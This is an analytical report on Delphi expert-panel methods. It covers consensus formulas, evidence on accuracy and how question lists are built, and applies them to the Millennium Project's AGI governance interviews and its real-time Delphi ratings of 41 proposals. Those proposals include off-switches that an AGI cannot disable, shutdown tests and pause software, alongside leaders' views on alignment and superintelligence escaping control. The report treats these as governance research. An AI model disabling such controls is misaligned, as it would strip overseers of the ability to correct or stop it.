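In the third questionnaire, the researchers told the panellists that the panel agreed that gene control would come but not on when. They asked each panellist for a new date, and asked anyone whose date was especially early or late to explain it. The median moved to 2000 and the middle half of the dates narrowed to 1989–2015.

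The fourth questionnaire gave the majority's view, that gene control would come by 2000, and the main argument against it. The dissenters thought doctors would have to intervene while an embryo was developing out of reach in the womb, so scientists would first have to learn to grow embryos outside it. After reading this, the panel kept its median of 2000, and the middle half of its estimates narrowed again, to 1990–2010. This was the final result, but readers of the study could also see the dissenters' argument and judge it for themselves.

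A second item, on drugs that change personality, behaved very differently.

| Questionnaire | Hereditary defects: median (middle half) | Personality drugs: median (middle half) |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2050 (1984–2050) |
| Third | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1980–2033) |
| Fourth | 2000 (1990–2010) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The median for the drugs moved by 67 years, but Gordon and Helmer had also reworded the item, and some of the panel's members had changed. The item began as "personality control drugs" and ended as the widespread, socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs, other than alcohol, to produce specific changes in personality. Gordon and Helmer could only guess that the clearer wording had helped to narrow the ranges, and they were even less sure what had moved the medians. Rewording an item between rounds is often right because it removes disagreements that were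 only about words, but it makes it hard to tell whether anyone was persuaded by argument.

The organisers also had a lot of discretion. They decided that 10 of the 49 items had reached a reasonable consensus after the second questionnaire, and they picked 17 of the other 39 as worth pursuing.

Most later studies skip the open first round and start from the organiser's own list. Rowe and Wright think this is a drawback, since panellists may find the list unbalanced or incomplete. They advise using 5 to 20 experts from different specialities, asking every panellist for reasons, and running about three rounds after any open one. The evidence on the number of rounds is thin. In one experiment they cite, accuracy improved up to the third round and then fell, while in another it improved up to the fourth. Extra rounds also cause panellists to drop out, and those who leave may be the busiest rather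 than the worst informed.

### Classic, policy and real-time Delphi

The RAND version, or classic Delphi, suits questions with a right answer that nobody yet knows, such as a date, a cost or a quantity. The organiser hopes the answers will converge, and can eventually check the result.

Many questions about governing AGI have no such answer. Whether a United Nations agency should license AGI systems depends on what people want as well as on what they know. Murray Turoff proposed the Policy Delphi for questions of this kind in 1970. Its purpose is to bring out the full range of options, the arguments for each and the assumptions behind the disagreements (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025, *Governing rapid technological change*). The organiser deliberately recruits people with different views and usually asks them to rate each option in several ways, such as how desirable and how likely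 it is. A single score would hide useful findings, such as an option that everyone wants but nobody expects. A Policy Delphi succeeds if it ends in a clear, well-explained split, whereas the same result in a classic Delphi shows at best how uncertain the experts are.

Theodore Gordon, who co-wrote the 1964 study, and Adam Pease introduced the real-time Delphi in 2006. It has no rounds. Panellists log in to a website, see how others have answered so far and edit their own answers as often as they like until the study closes. The Millennium Project's *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023) worked this way. A real-time study can ask for estimates or for opinions on policy. It suits a large panel spread across time zones, especially when members will answer only the questions they know something about. A study with rounds has to wait for its slowest members each time, and Gordon and Helmer's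 four questionnaires took more than half a year.

Dropping the rounds has several drawbacks. In a classic study, everyone gives a first answer before seeing anyone else's. In a real-time study, only the earliest participants do, unless the software hides the group's answers until each newcomer has submitted one. Otherwise, a few early answers can influence everyone who comes later. People who answer on the first day and never return don't see the arguments that others add afterwards, so the final average mixes considered judgements with first impressions. The organiser can't reword a confusing item halfway through without mixing answers to two different questions. There are also no fixed points at which to compare the panel's answers with its earlier ones, although software that stores every edit with its date could largely solve this.

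### When a panel counts as agreeing

"The experts agreed" can mean almost anything until the organiser states a consensus criterion. Suppose $n$ panellists rate an item from 1 to 5, panellist $i$ gives the rating $r_i$, and the median is $m$. One strict rule uses the share of ratings within one point of the median, $W$, and the share exactly on it, $M$:

$$W = \frac{\text{number of ratings with } |r_i - m| \le 1}{n}, \qquad M = \frac{\text{number of ratings with } r_i = m}{n}$$

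The panel agrees if $W \ge 90\%$ and $M > 60\%$. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, applied this rule to some of the ratings from a panel of 272 experts. Ojanen and colleagues, in a Policy Delphi on European AI governance, counted the combined share of the top two ratings instead:

$$T = \frac{\text{number of ratings of 4 or 5}}{n}$$

They called a share above 80% high consensus, above 70% medium and above 60% low, and applied the same thresholds to the combined share of 1s and 2s.

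Suppose twenty panellists rate the statement "governments should license AGI developers", and eleven choose 4 while nine choose 5. The median is 4, because more than half the panel chose it. Every rating is within one point of the median, so $W = 100\%$. But only eleven of the twenty ratings are exactly 4, so $M = 55\%$ and the item fails the strict rule. It passes the combined-share rule, with $T = 100\%$.

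If one more panellist moved from 5 to 4, the item would still fail the strict rule, because 12 out of 20 is exactly 60% and the rule requires more. If two more did, it would pass with 65%. Oddly, an item can pass because two of its strongest supporters lowered their ratings slightly. The strict rule measures whether panellists gave the *same* rating, while the combined share measures whether they are on the same side.

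The rules can also disagree the other way round. If thirteen panellists choose 3 and seven choose 4, then $W = 100\%$ and $M = 65\%$, so under the strict rule there is consensus that the proposal is middling. The combined share is only 35%, so under that rule there is no consensus. The combined share is usually more useful for deciding what to put in a treaty, while the strict rule is better for separating "important" from "extremely important". Either can be reasonable, but the organiser should fix and publish the rule before the first round, because picking it after seeing the answers would practically let them choose which items the experts agreed on.

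### Stability between rounds

Consensus describes the answers at one moment. Stability describes whether they are still moving, and Rowe and Wright report it as the accepted sign that an organiser can stop. A simple measure compares how many panellists chose each rating in two successive rounds. If $a_k$ people chose rating $k$ in the earlier round and $b_k$ in the later one, the net change is

$$C = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{5} |a_k - b_k|$$

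The formula divides by 2 because each person who moves changes two of the counts. Suppose the twenty panellists in the example had given two 3s, nine 4s and nine 5s in the previous round. The number of 3s then fell by two and the number of 4s rose by two, so $C = 4/40 = 10\%$. An organiser who had set a limit of, say, 15% would stop here, even though the item still fails the strict consensus rule.

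A panel can also be stable but sharply divided. If ten people choose 1 and ten choose 5 in two consecutive rounds, $C$ is zero and the median is 3, a rating that nobody gave. Rowe and Wright warn against running more rounds to force agreement when people have good grounds for their different answers. The organiser should report the split instead.

The measure can mislead in two ways. If one person moves from 2 to 4 and another moves from 4 to 2, the counts stay the same, so the measure shows no change. If dissenters drop out between rounds, the remaining panel may appear to have been persuaded. Comparing each person's answers across rounds, and including only people who took part in both, avoids both problems.

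### Whether Delphi improves judgement

Dalkey and his colleagues at RAND tested the method in 1968 on paid university students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. They used factual questions whose answers the students didn't know but could estimate, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students answered, saw the median and quartiles of the group's answers, and answered again. The group's median got more accurate on 89 questions, got less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80, so about 64% of the medians that changed improved. This is unlikely to be due to chance, but Dalkey describes the gain in accuracy as small and much less dramatic than the narrowing of the answers.

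In another of these tests, ten graduate students answered twenty questions, some by discussion and some by questionnaire. The questionnaire groups were more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion groups on 7, a difference too small to establish anything by itself. Robert Campbell got a stronger result from an experiment in which he randomly split two graduate seminars in business forecasting. Half the students used Delphi to forecast 16 economic series for early 1966, and half used whatever methods they liked. Dalkey reports that the Delphi forecasts were more accurate in 13 cases and the others in 2.

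The harshest criticism also came from RAND, in Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and related publications and judged the method against professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He found vague questions, no systematic way of choosing experts, and snap judgements on complicated subjects. Experts and lay people often gave indistinguishable answers. He recommended that companies and governments drop conventional Delphi until experiments had shown that it worked.

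Sackman's complaints about questions and experts concern how people run Delphi studies, and they apply to any careless panel today. He had less support for his verdict on accuracy. He admitted that he had suggested but not proved that most Delphi results were unreliable, and he did not systematically compare Delphi with other forecasting methods. That comparison matters because Delphi is worth using if it does better than the alternative, such as a committee.

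*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews later experiments that compared Delphi with other group methods. Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. Other studies compared them with "statistical groups", in which the researcher averages the answers of people who never interact. Delphi groups did better in twelve of these studies, worse in two, and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured methods.

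The tally of twelve to two somewhat overstates the evidence for the method. In their later chapter, Rowe and Wright say that only five of the twelve studies reported significant gains in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those may have used the same data. The other seven gave qualified support. In one, panels got better at predicting when an event would happen but not whether it would. But many experimenters used students and simplified versions of the procedure that left out written reasons, so the experiments may understate what a good expert panel can do.

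Jolson and Rossow ran separate panels of computing staff and naval personnel in 1971. Accuracy rose over the rounds when the questions were in a panel's own field and fell when they were not. Feedback from people who know little about a question can apparently make everyone's answers less accurate. This matters a great deal for panels on AGI, whose members often rate questions well outside their own subjects.

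A later and larger experiment found a smaller advantage. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, eleven for each method. In a nominal group, members write down estimates alone, discuss them, and then write final estimates alone. In a prediction market, they bet on the answer. All the groups estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000.

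| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 |
| Face-to-face meetings | 7.21 |

The four methods did not differ significantly overall. Delphi beat the meetings on two questions and never did significantly worse, and it was the only method that significantly improved on a plain average of its members' first estimates. The students had no bosses in the room and probably knew much the same things, so their meetings avoided most of the problems that Delphi is supposed to fix. Those problems would be more likely in a meeting of ministers, company executives and junior researchers. The students preferred meeting in person. The Delphi groups reported the most disagreement but also the most confidence in their results, perhaps because they could see the disagreement.

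### Agreement and social pressure

Sackman's most serious criticism was that Delphi produces "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Panellists who see they are far from the median may move towards it simply because it is the median. Anonymity spares them embarrassment in front of colleagues, but they still know their answers differ from most of the panel's.

Dalkey's own data partly support the charge. The further a student's first answer was from the median, the more likely the student was to change it, an effect Dalkey calls the "pull of the median." Distance from the true answer had a much weaker effect. After the second round, the groups were more wrong than their narrower spread suggested, and Dalkey concluded that they had converged too much. Brown describes a 1964 RAND experiment in which one group saw feedback and a control group answered the questions a second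 time without it. Both groups converged, and the group with feedback converged more, but on the second round it was no more accurate.

The defence of convergence is that when poorly informed people move towards a middle that well-informed people already occupy, the group's average improves and deferring to the others is sensible. In Dalkey's experiments, the students who kept their first answers were more accurate on average than those who changed them. The defence works only if the people who keep their answers know more and are not merely stubborn.

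Giving panellists reasons as feedback may also help. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave one set of panellists only averages, another only reasons, and a third no feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the others, but their changes tended to be improvements. Dalkey had earlier added reasons to the averages and found no evidence that they helped. Still, when a panellist changes an answer because of an argument, readers can examine that argument.

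The defence is weaker for questions about priorities and policy. If a panel is ranking governance measures, there may be no true answer to draw panellists towards it, in which case only the median would pull them. The facts and arguments that panellists share can still improve their views, but nobody can check afterwards whether they did. An organiser can publish the first-round answers beside the final ones to show how much of the agreement existed before any feedback. A larger panel could copy the 1964 experiment and ask a random group of members to reconsider their ratings without seeing anyone else's. Any extra agreement among the rest would then be the effect of the feedback, and the reasons they gave would help to show whether it came from argument or conformity.

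## How a set of governance questions is assembled

Panellists in a Delphi study can revise their answers several times, but they usually cannot change the questions. The organisers choose the issues and word them before the panel sees the list. They build such lists in four main ways, and each tends to leave something out.

### Four routes to a list

The quickest way to assemble a set of governance questions is for a small committee to read the literature and write the questions itself. The questions will fit together because the same few people worded them all, but they will reflect the committee's assumptions. An issue that no member has read about or takes seriously will not appear.

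Organisers can avoid this by asking the panel first, as Gordon and Helmer did in 1964. For the 2020 research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress*, the organisers sent experts four open questions about which research topics mattered most, with no limit on the length of replies. The experts then rated the topics for importance and feasibility. Which topics come up depends heavily on who is invited. These organisers mainly wanted people with experience in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting, so they got the topics that such people think of. Someone also has to condense the long replies into short items, and can easily merge an unusual suggestion into a more familiar one.

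Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2011), in *Methods for collaboratively identifying research priorities and emerging issues*, describe a series of much larger exercises on conservation, in which they collected questions from hundreds of people and cut them down by voting. In the first, on ecological questions that mattered to British policymakers, 654 people produced 1,003 questions. Thirty-nine people then met for two days. The 11 academics among them could improve the wording and point out questions that researchers had already answered, but had no vote. The others put gold stars on roughly the best tenth of the questions and silver stars on roughly the next tenth, and only questions with a star went forward. That left 188, which smaller groups cut to 100 the next day.

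A later worldwide exercise started with 2,291 questions from 761 people. The organisers asked participants to vote in advance for about 5% of them, but many voted for more, and 1,655 questions received at least one vote. The workshop then had two days to cut these to 100, which left little time for each. Future Earth's *Any questions?* (2014) reports that people have since used the procedure in plant science, mineralogy and forestry. Dusic, Doubleday and colleagues, in *A Collaboratively-Derived Science-Policy Research Agenda*, applied a similar procedure to the relationship between science and policy.

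Voting favours issues that the voters recognise. In a separate exercise on emerging issues, Sutherland and colleagues tried to correct for this by asking voters whether they had already heard of each one. Their rules for what counts as a good question are a bigger obstacle for AGI. A question must have a factual answer that does not depend on value judgements, and it must not be answerable with "yes", "no" or "it all depends". These rules suit ecology, but "Should future AGIs be assigned rights?", one of the Millennium Project's questions, breaks at least two of them. An exercise of this kind on AGI would probably produce good research topics but leave out many of the choices that governments have to make.

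The last route is to merge lists that other people have published. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 74 existing frameworks and sorted most of the 1,725 risks they contained into 24 categories. This covers more than a committee could list from memory. But the method misses risks that nobody has written about, and merged categories can become so broad that they overlap.

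### Who wrote the Millennium Project's questions

The Millennium Project's AGI Steering Committee reviewed articles, conference proceedings and online sources, then wrote 22 questions. The project's report lists an AGI team of nine, including Glenn, Theodore Gordon and Paul Werbos. Werbos, who had retired from the US National Science Foundation, is also listed among the respondents.

Much of the list predates the study. Glenn's earlier paper for the European Commission contains 13 questions about future AGI, and all but two reappear in recognisable form among the 22. One of the two was how officials would design bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) if they were starting today. The other was how far AGI thought leaders and stakeholders agree on the framing of governance issues. It is a pity that the committee dropped this one, because the answers would have tested the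 list itself. Glenn's paper also has sections on who owns what an AGI produces, who pays for the damage it causes and what happens to jobs, none of which the 22 questions cover directly.

The table paraphrases the questions and counts the people whom the report quotes under each.

| Group | Question in brief | People quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 1. How might today's AI develop into AGI? | 31 |
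| | 2. What are the most serious outcomes if nobody governs that path, or governs it badly? | 29 |
| | 3. What initial conditions for AGI would prevent an unwelcome superintelligence later? | 20 |
| Values | 4. What values does AGI need beyond those already proposed for AI? | 13 |
| | 5. If treaties need a ranking of values, which come first? | 7 |
| | 6. How can people achieve alignment, and what should they do if they can't? | 18 |
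| Governance | 7. How can rivals in an "arms race" cooperate on agreements? | 15 |
| | 8. What models are there for governing AGI globally? | 15 |
| | 9. What harm could attempts to govern AGI do? | 6 |
| | 10. Should AGIs have rights? | 11 |
| | 11. How can governance adapt to problems nobody foresaw? | 8 |
| | 12. What trials could inform the text of a treaty? | 7 |
| | 13. How can treaties keep power from becoming more centralised? | 5 |
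| | 14. Where is the best work on global governance of AGI? | 4 |
| Control | 15. What enforcement powers would a treaty need? | 7 |
| | 16. How can authorities keep criminals and terrorists from using AGI? | 10 |
| | 17. If audits have to be continuous, how would they deal with values? | 5 |
| | 18. What disruptions could make enforcement harder? | 5 |
| | 19. How can governance correct harmful acts that an AGI's "utility functions" did not anticipate? | 7 |
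| | 20. How will quantum computing affect control of AGI? | 6 |
| | 21. How can agreements keep an arms race from escalating into war? | 12 |
| Last | 22. What else needs an answer? | 7 |

The report quotes an average of 27 people on each of the three questions about AGI's origins and about eight on each question about its governance or control. Because the leaders could choose which questions to answer, every question about governing AGI, the study's subject, received fewer opinions than any question about its origins.

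### What the leaders answered

The leaders disagreed about whether developers could reach AGI by enlarging existing models or whether something was missing. One anonymous respondent, a specialist in existential risk who had retired from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, thought in 2023 that AGI could arrive within one to five years. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wanted researchers to abandon generative models, the kind behind chatbots. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expected the missing ideas to take at least a decade to emerge. The OECD retiree explains that the answer matters because regulators need to supervise only a few AI companies, cloud providers and chip makers if AGI requires enormous scale, but will have to police a very large number of people if clever methods can produce it with modest computing power.

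The leaders' fears also lead to conflicting remedies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the OECD retiree feared extinction, so they wanted to stop or pause development. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, worried most about incompetent AI already making important decisions, so he wanted more intelligent AI. Asked for initial conditions that would prevent a harmful superintelligence, Russell wanted proof that a system was safe. If that was too hard, he would allow only designs that permit such proofs, such as systems that just answer yes or no. Goertzel put more weight on an AI's experience, arguing that AIs that develop by teaching children are likely to turn out better than those that develop by spying on people.

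The questions about values produced the least agreement. Seven people answered the question about priorities, and their proposals included compassion, avoiding human extinction, fundamental human rights, freedom from government regulation, and a "red button" for shutting systems down. Goertzel thought listing values was mostly for show. He argued that chatbots could already describe what an ethical person would do; the problem was that companies and governments would use AI for their own ends.

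Alignment means making an AI system's goals match what people want. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows how to do it and that work on AGI should stop. Russell considers perfect alignment unnecessary. He thinks a system that remains uncertain about what people want will ask before doing anything potentially harmful and let them switch it off.

When the leaders discussed global governance, several turned to the IAEA, which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and inspects for weapons. Lambert Hogenhout, who ran data analytics at the UN Secretariat, explained the limits of this comparison most carefully. Atomic bombs already existed when states created the agency. Building one takes rare materials and special equipment, whereas AI researchers publish their methods and the hardware is widely available. AI also lacks a boundary as clear as the one between nuclear power and nuclear bombs. The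 OECD retiree added that existing regimes can survive some cheating, but a single uncontrolled superintelligence might be fatal.

Yoshua Bengio was more hopeful about cooperation because the superpowers had signed nuclear treaties during the Cold War. An anonymous respondent from the Russian Academy of Science thought no serious global cooperation was possible, and suspected any global system would quietly protect whichever country was ahead.

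Some of the narrower governance questions drew more practical answers. An anonymous respondent at a Chinese foreign-policy institute recommended copying the Tallinn Manual, in which scholars and experts drafted rules on cyber warfare that states could later turn into a treaty. Goertzel would extend rights to AGIs once they could voluntarily enter a social contract. Because AGIs could copy themselves and immediately outvote everyone, he would have humans vote on human issues and AIs on AI issues. Domingos called the idea of AI rights ridiculous.

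The OECD retiree and Goertzel were furthest apart on enforcement, though both thought that reliably controlling AGI worldwide would take extreme force. The retiree therefore wanted a legal right, as a last resort, to invade a country and replace its leaders. Goertzel compared such control to Orwell's *1984* and preferred to let anyone take part in developing AGI, as with the Linux operating system. Yudong Yang, of Alibaba's research institute, proposed a middle course of inspections, fines and sanctions. Irakli Beridze, who works on AI at a UN crime research institute, wanted companies to take part in negotiations, as the chemical industry had for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

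The final question let respondents choose their own subject. Domingos asked how AI will change ethics, as the contraceptive pill did. If he is right, the value rankings that question 5 asks for may not last. The OECD retiree asked what people should do if they conclude that nobody can make a superintelligence safe. The answer might be a moratorium of 10 to 20 years, followed in the extreme case by destroying most of the world's computers. The retiree also pointed out that hardly anyone has tried to imagine a good life without digital technology. Both questions are better than some on the committee's list, and an open first round would have given the whole panel a chance to answer them.

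### Assumptions built into the questions

Several questions take a disputed point for granted, and some respondents objected.

| Question | What it takes for granted | A respondent who resisted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Superintelligence could come after AGI | Werbos: an AGI built on quantum computing would already be a superintelligence |
| 10 | People will decide who gets rights | Werbos: perhaps people will have to persuade AGIs to grant rights to them |
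| 12 and 15 | States will negotiate a treaty that can work | Goertzel: states would sign treaties and then disobey them |
| 17 | Audits have to be continuous | None of the five who answered disputed this |
| 19 | An AGI has a utility function, a formula that scores how good each outcome is | David Kelley of AGI Lab: the question is "nonsensical", because his systems have none |

The assumption about audits follows from the study's definition of AGI, which includes the ability to edit its own code. As Glenn argues in the earlier paper, a yearly check like a financial audit would not be enough for a system that keeps rewriting itself. The assumption in question 3 also fits the project's definition of superintelligence as AGI that has become independent of people.

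These questions would need different wording under a different definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues require neither autonomy nor self-editing, so a system could count as AGI on their scale while its code stayed fixed between releases. An inspector could then certify each version once, and whether audits should be continuous would be an open question. People could still ask about superintelligence, but they would first have to argue that it was likely to follow from AGI.

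Question 15 assumes a treaty, which no definition of AGI implies. The assumption comes from the project's own position, stated in its report before the first question, that without international rules in place before AGI arrives, a superintelligence could emerge "not to our liking". A respondent who would rather rely on national law or insurance has to dispute the question's premise before answering it. "Who should enforce limits on AGI, and with what powers?" would have covered the same issue without choosing the institution in advance.

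The committee was more careful in other questions. Question 5 begins with "if", question 6 allows that alignment may be impossible, and question 9 asks whether governance might backfire. Question 17 at least makes its assumption explicit by beginning with "Assuming".

### Two versions of the wording

An appendix to the report reproduces the project's interview questions. Seven of them differ from the headings above the answers. Some changes are trivial, such as "treaty" becoming "agreement" in question 12, but three could affect how people read the answers.

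| Question | Interview wording | Report heading |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | "key initial conditions" for AGI | "key initial conditions, rules, guardrails" for AGI |
| 8 | "options or models" for "global governance of AGI" | "options" for "successful governance of the emergence of AGI" |
| 15 | Powers to make "an international AGI treaty" effective | Powers to make "a UN Convention on AGI" effective |

The change to question 3 may have come from Vint Cerf, a Google vice-president, who began his answer by suggesting that "rules" or "guardrails" might be clearer than "initial conditions". The heading for question 8 makes the answers look like recipes for success, which the interview question did not ask for.

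The change to question 15 matters most, because a UN convention is only one kind of treaty. The OECD retiree, for example, suggested elsewhere in the report that national laws and agreements between a few leading countries might be enough at first. Someone who skims the headings could count every answer as support for a UN convention. One Chinese respondent does refer to "the UN convention", so the project may have sent people different versions of the question, in which case the report mixes answers to both.

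Below the questions, the appendix also lists seven possible governance models, with the organisers' short verdict on each. They describe a body like the IAEA as "likely to be too static to manage AGI", and a new kind of decentralised institution as possibly the most effective but the hardest to establish. Anyone who read these notes before answering question 8 knew which answers the organisers favoured.

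### Why this phase was not a Delphi study

The first phase had almost none of the features that define a Delphi study. The report names all but six of the 55 leaders. The leaders did not rate anything or revise their answers after seeing the others', and the organisers calculated no group result.

Some of the people quoted may not have known they were taking part. The list of leaders credits Sam Altman's views to YouTube and OpenAI's blog, and one of Yudkowsky's answers is a post on Twitter. Statements made for other purposes do not always fit the questions they appear under. Under the question about organised crime and terrorism, Elon Musk argues for a regulator that would stop companies from cutting corners, but he does not mention criminals or terrorists. The closest thing to Delphi feedback is a public exchange in which LeCun compared alignment to company law and Yudkowsky listed reasons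 why AGIs would be harder to restrain than corporations.

The report also quotes ChatGPT, which is not one of the 55, on questions 19 and 21. On question 19, ChatGPT proposes a "pause command" that would trace a harmful decision back to its source, and warns that software patches could build up and cause new anomalies. Glenn's earlier paper contains the proposal and the warning in nearly the same words, so someone had probably given the chatbot his text.

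The Millennium Project presented this phase as groundwork for its real-time Delphi, and the report serves that purpose well as a collection of arguments. Counting the opinions in it would be a mistake, because a tally would mostly reflect who had time to answer. Goertzel appears under 21 of the 22 questions and the OECD retiree under 19.

### Question sets in other studies

Saeri and colleagues gave their panel the 24 risk categories from the AI Risk Repository, which some of the research team had helped to build. The list is broad, and some categories overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI as a weapon, while "dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from what AI can do, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. The researchers concede that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Two panellists with the same concern could therefore have had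 different categories in mind.

Another category, harm to AI systems, did not fit the scale. The organisers had taken their severity definitions from other sources, which described harm to people and institutions but not to machines. They told panellists to adapt the column on human and civil rights, and several panellists said their ratings reflected confusion about the framing rather than a view of the risk's importance. The organisers left this category out of their main chart. A trial run of the list and the scale together might have caught the problem.

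A list of risks also can't replace the Millennium Project's questions. It can show which risks a panel fears most, but it has no items on treaties or inspections. A panellist can rate the centralisation of power as a severe risk without knowing which institution could prevent it.

Ojanen and colleagues drew their questions from background research on AI governance and tested them at an expert roundtable in Brussels in October 2023, six months before inviting people to fill in the questionnaire. The experts approved of the general scope. This is reassuring, although people who already work on a subject are better at spotting a badly framed question than a missing one.

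The first questionnaire had 18 items. Eight asked respondents how probable and desirable a development was, such as the EU setting up citizen panels on AI, and others asked them to rank ready-made lists of issues. Respondents complained that ranking was difficult because many options seemed equally important. The organisers dropped ranking from the second questionnaire, which had 12 items, and focused on concrete policies raised in the first round. The panel thus influenced what it was asked, but changing the items made it impossible to track how opinions on the same item shifted between rounds.

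*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) began at an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Its organisers combined the International AI Safety Report with existing research agendas from companies, government institutes and academics, then revised the text over several rounds of comments, aiming to capture points of broad consensus. Slattery's work was among their sources, so any similarity between this list and the 24 risks is weaker evidence than if the two lists were independent.

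Drafting by comment also tends to remove whatever people disagree about. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports a "high level of expert agreement", but a procedure designed to reach agreement would produce some of that anyway. The update followed a second meeting in May 2026, with contributors from 13 countries. It added a fourth area, society's resilience to failures and misuse, to the original three (assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release), because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

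The update sets priorities on child sexual abuse material and on chatbots that reinforce users' harmful beliefs, neither of which appears in the Millennium Project's 22 questions. The Singapore documents, however, cover only technical research, so they leave out whether AGI should have rights and what powers a treaty would need.

David Wood, who founded London Futurists and belonged to the Millennium Project's AGI team, compiled a public survey that overlaps more with the 22 questions. According to Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, the survey drew on the project's interim findings, and its results would feed back into the study. Unlike the project, Wood made his definition of AGI the subject of the first question. He defines AGI as a system that runs without active human help and matches people at predicting, planning, experimenting and learning in every field,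 including at finding ways to improve itself. He does not assume that it will choose its own goals.

Participants disagreed about the definition in familiar ways. One wanted it to be simply "all the cognitive abilities of an adult human", and another wanted it to include the potential to grow into a superintelligence. A third said that some people imagine the Terminator films and others a really good chatbot. These comments make the later answers easier to interpret.

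Wood's survey also covers some topics missing from the project's list. It includes questions about economic upheaval, the chance that AI will rapidly kill a billion people within ten years of AGI's arrival, and whether one dominant AGI would be safer than many competing ones. Wood planned to add questions that participants suggested and to let people update their answers, and he likened the survey to a Delphi study. The survey is closer to a Delphi study than the project's interviews are, because participants could respond to one another's reasons. But anyone could join, and the organisers chose which comments to publish.

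Even careful questions can fail because of their answer options. Wood asked when AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. The choices ran from "already here" through several intervals up to 50 years, and the next choice after that was "beyond 2200". No option fit someone who expected AGI in 2120.

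## The Millennium Project's ratings of AGI rules and their path to the United Nations

The Millennium Project turned the leaders' answers to its 22 questions into a list of proposals, then asked a broader panel, including diplomats, lawyers, futurists and ethicists, to rate them. The panel answered between 15 November and 31 December 2023 in a real-time Delphi, which let them edit their answers as often as they liked. The project published the results in April 2024 as *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence*. A year later, Glenn took a much shorter set of proposals to the United Nations, which was already setting up its own AI bodies.

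### From 22 questions to 41 proposals

Glenn's team wrote the proposals itself. It did not explain which answers led to which proposals, but some links are clear. Question 17 assumed that audits of AGI must be continuous, and several proposals involve continuous monitoring. Question 19 asked how to correct harmful acts that an AGI's "utility functions" did not anticipate. The matching proposal is for built-in software that pauses the AGI after such an act and triggers an investigation. This proposal closely resembles the "pause command" that ChatGPT suggested in Phase 1, and it still assumes that an AGI has a utility function, which one of the leaders had disputed. Other questions led to no proposals. None of the proposals covers rights for AGIs or quantum computing, although several panellists raised quantum computing in their comments.

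The survey presented six lists of seven items, made up of 41 proposals and one entry called "Others". Two lists covered the design of a UN agency for AGI, two covered what that agency should check before certifying a country's licensing system, and two covered rules for AGI in general. All six were limited to nonmilitary systems. Panellists who did not want a UN agency could only give low scores or object in the comments.

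Panellists scored each proposal out of 10, and the project ranked the proposals by the percentage of respondents who gave a 9 or a 10.

| Proposal, in brief | Share giving 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable its human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person | 74% |
| Unauthorised people or machines cannot operate or change an AGI | 73% |
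| People and automatic systems can turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules | 70% |
| No subliminal or psychological manipulation | 68% |
| The UN agency can deter AGI arms races | 66% |
| No changing of historical records | 66% |
| An AGI cannot work its own power switch or another AGI's | 66% |
| Developers prove that automatic shutdown works | 65% |
| … | … |
| Users keep a log of AGI use, like a flight recorder | 33% |
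| Every AGI contains UN governance software, updated like anti-virus software | 33% |
| Embedded software connects every AGI to governments for continuous real-time audit | 29% |
| An AGI has a "rich self-reflective and compassionate capability" | 29% |
| The UN agency learns from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties | 28% |

Four of the top nine proposals are about switching an AGI off. They overlap so much that they amount to one strong result, that the panel wanted people to be able to stop an AGI.

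Rules for the AGI itself generally rated higher than powers for governments or the UN. One panellist rated the rules higher because they were clear and applied strictly to the AGI. National licensing of AGI, on which the whole scheme depends, got only 39%. The leaders had been asked to assume continuous audits, but a licensing system that included them got 44%, and the real-time version got 29%. Software that pauses an AGI after an unexpected act got 55%, perhaps because it responds to a specific event and does not give a government a permanent connection to the system.

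The scores are hard to interpret because the survey asked what "should" be included but, unlike a typical Policy Delphi, did not ask separately what was feasible. Panellists handled this differently. One liked the idea of UN governance software but gave it a 7 because it was unrealistic. Another gave a 7 to the proposal that AGIs should distinguish how people act from how they should act, doubting it was possible but wanting developers to try. A panellist gave a 10 to the proposal to watch for early signs of superintelligence, mostly because a high score would make people more likely to discuss the subject.

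A low share of top ratings also does not show that the panel rejected a proposal. The other 72% of respondents could have given the arms-control proposal mostly 8s or mostly 2s, and the project did not publish the full range of scores for the 41 proposals. The arms-control proposal itself was odd because the treaty banning biological weapons has no formal verification system to learn from.

### The panellists' objections

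The project also published the panellists' comments, nearly all without names. In many of them, panellists question whether anyone could carry out proposals that scored well.

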